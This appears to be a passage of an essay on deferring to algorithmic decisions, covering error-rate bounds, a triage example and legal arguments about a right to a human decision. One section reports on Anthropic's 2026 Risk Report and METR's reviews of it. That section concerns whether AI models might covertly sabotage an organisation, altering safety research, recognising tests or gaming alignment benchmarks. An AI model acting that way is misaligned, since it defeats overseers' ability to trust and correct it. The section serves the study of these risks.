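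Over-reliance and needless overriding need opposite remedies. A rule that merely puts "a human in the loop" addresses neither, and because it doesn't define the person's job, nobody can judge whether they do it well. If the nurse's job is to catch shifted cases, the hospital can tell her which signs to look for, then count how many shifted cases she catches (h) and how many ordinary cases she takes over from the program (f).

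### Failures that no test has found

All the examples so far treat every mistake as equally bad. Some failures are rare and far more harmful, and testers may never have seen one. If a program has passed n random tests without such a failure, the highest failure rate p still compatible with that result at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a program makes no errors in n tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 tests. The bound isn't an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. But at a rate of 0.1%, a program that handles 50,000 patients a year could fail 50 times.

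Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on the harm. On ordinary cases, the program in the break-even example makes four fewer mistakes per 100 patients than the person does. Suppose that a severe failure is as harmful as 1,000 ordinary mistakes and that the person never fails in this way. The program's whole advantage disappears if it fails severely once in 25,000 patients. Ruling that out at the 95% level would take about 75,000 tests without a failure. (A real person may also fail severely now and then, and the hospital would need far more supervised decisions than one nurse can supply to find out.)

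The bound also applies only to a mix of cases like the one tested. Suppose the program always fails on a kind of case that makes up one in 5,000 cases, and never fails on any other. Its failure rate of 0.02% is within the bound, and there is a 55% chance that 3,000 random tests would include no such case and so find no failures. If the program then moves to a hospital where such cases make up one in 50, it will fail in 2% of cases, 20 times the bound. Because copies of a program tend to fail on the same cases, the failure rate could rise at many sites at once.

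### A risk without an error rate

For some of the most serious risks, nobody has a meaningful count of tests and failures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers whether the company's AI models might use their access to an organisation's systems to sabotage it, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic's argument is a chain of claims whose likelihood it rates in words. It judges that its models are "unlikely" to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and that Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to limit the harm if such misalignment exists.

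Words like these are hard to combine. Suppose a disaster requires two independent events, each described in a report as "unlikely". A reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 5% gets a combined risk of 0.25%, while one who takes it to mean 20% gets 4%, sixteen times as much. The claims also depend on one another. If models could act covertly after all, the fact that staff have seen no severe misalignment would be much weaker evidence that there is none.

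In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

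The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

A verdict based on a model's limited capabilities becomes weaker whenever a more capable model arrives. Anthropic lists two such limitations in its own analysis: capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Either could prevent a clean test record from carrying over to new conditions.

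In March, METR (2026) had judged the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to be "very low but not negligible", partly because weeks of public use had brought no major incident. Like 3,000 tests without a failure, that record is evidence against frequent and visible failures in ordinary use, but much weaker evidence against sabotage that a model would attempt only in rare circumstances or would conceal.

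Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, saying there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. Cotra, who also works at METR, thinks companies' safety claims are too imprecise for outsiders to verify or disprove. Cotra proposes publishing far more of the underlying evidence, including the evidence behind evaluators' judgments, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions.

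An employer doesn't know how likely a particular engineer is to commit sabotage either, though it has long experience of engineers in general. So in this case neither the machine nor the person has a known error rate. The decision whether to defer depends on how convincing the arguments are, and even though it is easy to run millions of tests on a program, those tests do little to settle it.

### Who decides what counts as better

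European data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by machines. In 2020, the law professor Aziz Huq examined the case for a general right to a human decision and rejected it. *A Right to a Better Decision*, by the law professor Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, summarizes Huq's reasoning with approval. Huq argues that it isn't clear human minds are less opaque than machines, and that officials, like machines, often give no reasons for their decisions, for instance when police stop someone in the street. He sees no reason to prefer human errors unless machine errors are harder to remedy. In his view, a person wronged by a faulty program is owed a decision from a better program rather than "a reliably unreliable human one".

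This is the most careful of the legal arguments related to the argument from measurability. Huq limits it by accepting that machines may be worse at decisions that depend on fundamental value choices. Coglianese adds that governments must test and validate their tools and audit them repeatedly. Those requirements matter a great deal when conditions change. In the break-even example, a right to the better decision would entitle people to the program's decision when 10% of cases are shifted and to a person's when 30% are, so an office that stopped measuring could violate the right without knowing it.

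Solove and Matsumi think comparing human and machine error rates is often a mistake. Their essay criticizes the "Awful Human Argument", which holds that machines should take over because humans make poor decisions. In their example, whether a defendant committed a crime has a correct answer, but the right length of a prison sentence depends on what punishment is for, and without an agreed standard there is no error rate to compare. Even predictions of reoffending are hard to check, because the sentence and the conditions in prison affect what the person does later.

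That objection is strong for sentencing but much weaker where an outcome settles the question, such as whether a defendant comes to court. Solove and Matsumi limit their claim to decisions that seriously affect individuals and largely set aside uses such as driving. They worry that a court will concentrate on the part of a decision that a machine can predict and neglect how much weight that part deserves.

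They also argue that consistency can make bias worse. Suppose half of all lenders share a prejudice against some group. An otherwise qualified applicant from that group who tries three lenders at random has about a one in eight chance of meeting the prejudice every time. If all the lenders use one program with the same prejudice, the applicant will meet it every time. The counterargument is that a consistent bias is easier to find and repair, as with the health-care program that predicted cost, but this helps applicants only if somebody looks for the bias.

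Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, raises a different difficulty for Huq and Coglianese. They assume that people know what a better decision is. People often don't, even when they know all the facts, which Cox calls normative uncertainty. Designers usually pick one objective for a machine and apply it to every case. Cox argues that simply picking one is irrational, partly because it ignores the stakes.

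An invented triage policy makes the point concrete. A hospital's managers think it 60% likely that missing an urgent patient is as bad as two false alarms and 40% likely that it is as bad as twenty. If a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm, staff should call a doctor whenever the risk exceeds 1/(1 + c). Picking the likelier view puts the threshold at 33%. Averaging the two views gives a c of 9.2 and a threshold of about 10%. The averaged policy calls many more doctors because a miss would be so much worse if the second view were right. (Averaging is only one possible response, and it assumes that the two views measure harm on a common scale.)

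Cox therefore thinks the important question is how many cases a single choice should govern. A self-driving car has no time for debate in an emergency, so a rule fixed in advance is probably unavoidable. Courts, however, may exist partly to work through hard cases one at a time. Cox doesn't claim to have a general answer, but also undermines a favourite argument of critics who demand explanations from machines. Human judges who are unsure what they ought to do, and who respond rationally to that doubt, generally can't give that kind of explanation.

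A measured error rate does not reduce this uncertainty. If the managers are unsure whether the threshold should be 10% or 33%, they are also unsure which of the program's answers are errors.

### When measurement does support deference

Where people agree on the reference standard, being able to measure errors can justify deference if certain conditions hold, and an organisation can check whether they do. The first condition is that it measures the error rate on a random sample of current cases with correct answers, instead of relying on an old rate. In the break-even example, the hospital might check 400 patients a month, provided it learns their outcomes soon enough to act on them.

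Staff also need results by subgroup. At the break-even point, the program's average error rate of 10.8% combines rates of 6% and 30%. If staff know this and can recognise the patients with the higher rate, they can hand those patients over and bring the overall error rate down towards 7.6%. Small subgroups need separate samples, because a monthly sample of 400 would include only a few patients from each.

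Before the program goes into use, the hospital should also set the number of mistakes at which it will withdraw the program. Otherwise, managers can explain away each bad month as bad luck. Suppose the limit is 40 mistakes in a month's sample of 400 cases. If nearly all the patients are ordinary, so that the program's error rate is 6%, the chance of a false alarm in a given month is well under 1%. If 30% are shifted, the error rate is 13.2%, and the first month's sample has about a 97% chance of reaching the limit.

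Finally, the hospital has to measure the nurse's errors in the same way and over the same period as the program's. A threshold of 40 mistakes may be based on the nurse's old error rate of 10%. If one case in six is shifted, the program's error rate is also 10%, so the rule for withdrawing the program has about an even chance of triggering. But the nurse's rate has risen to 10.7%, so withdrawing the program would slightly increase errors.

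The hospital can measure her current error rate by having her assess a random share of patients without seeing the program's answers. This makes errors more likely for those patients while the program is more accurate than she is, and high-risk patients may need a second check. It also keeps her in practice for when the hospital withdraws the program and she has to take over all the patients.
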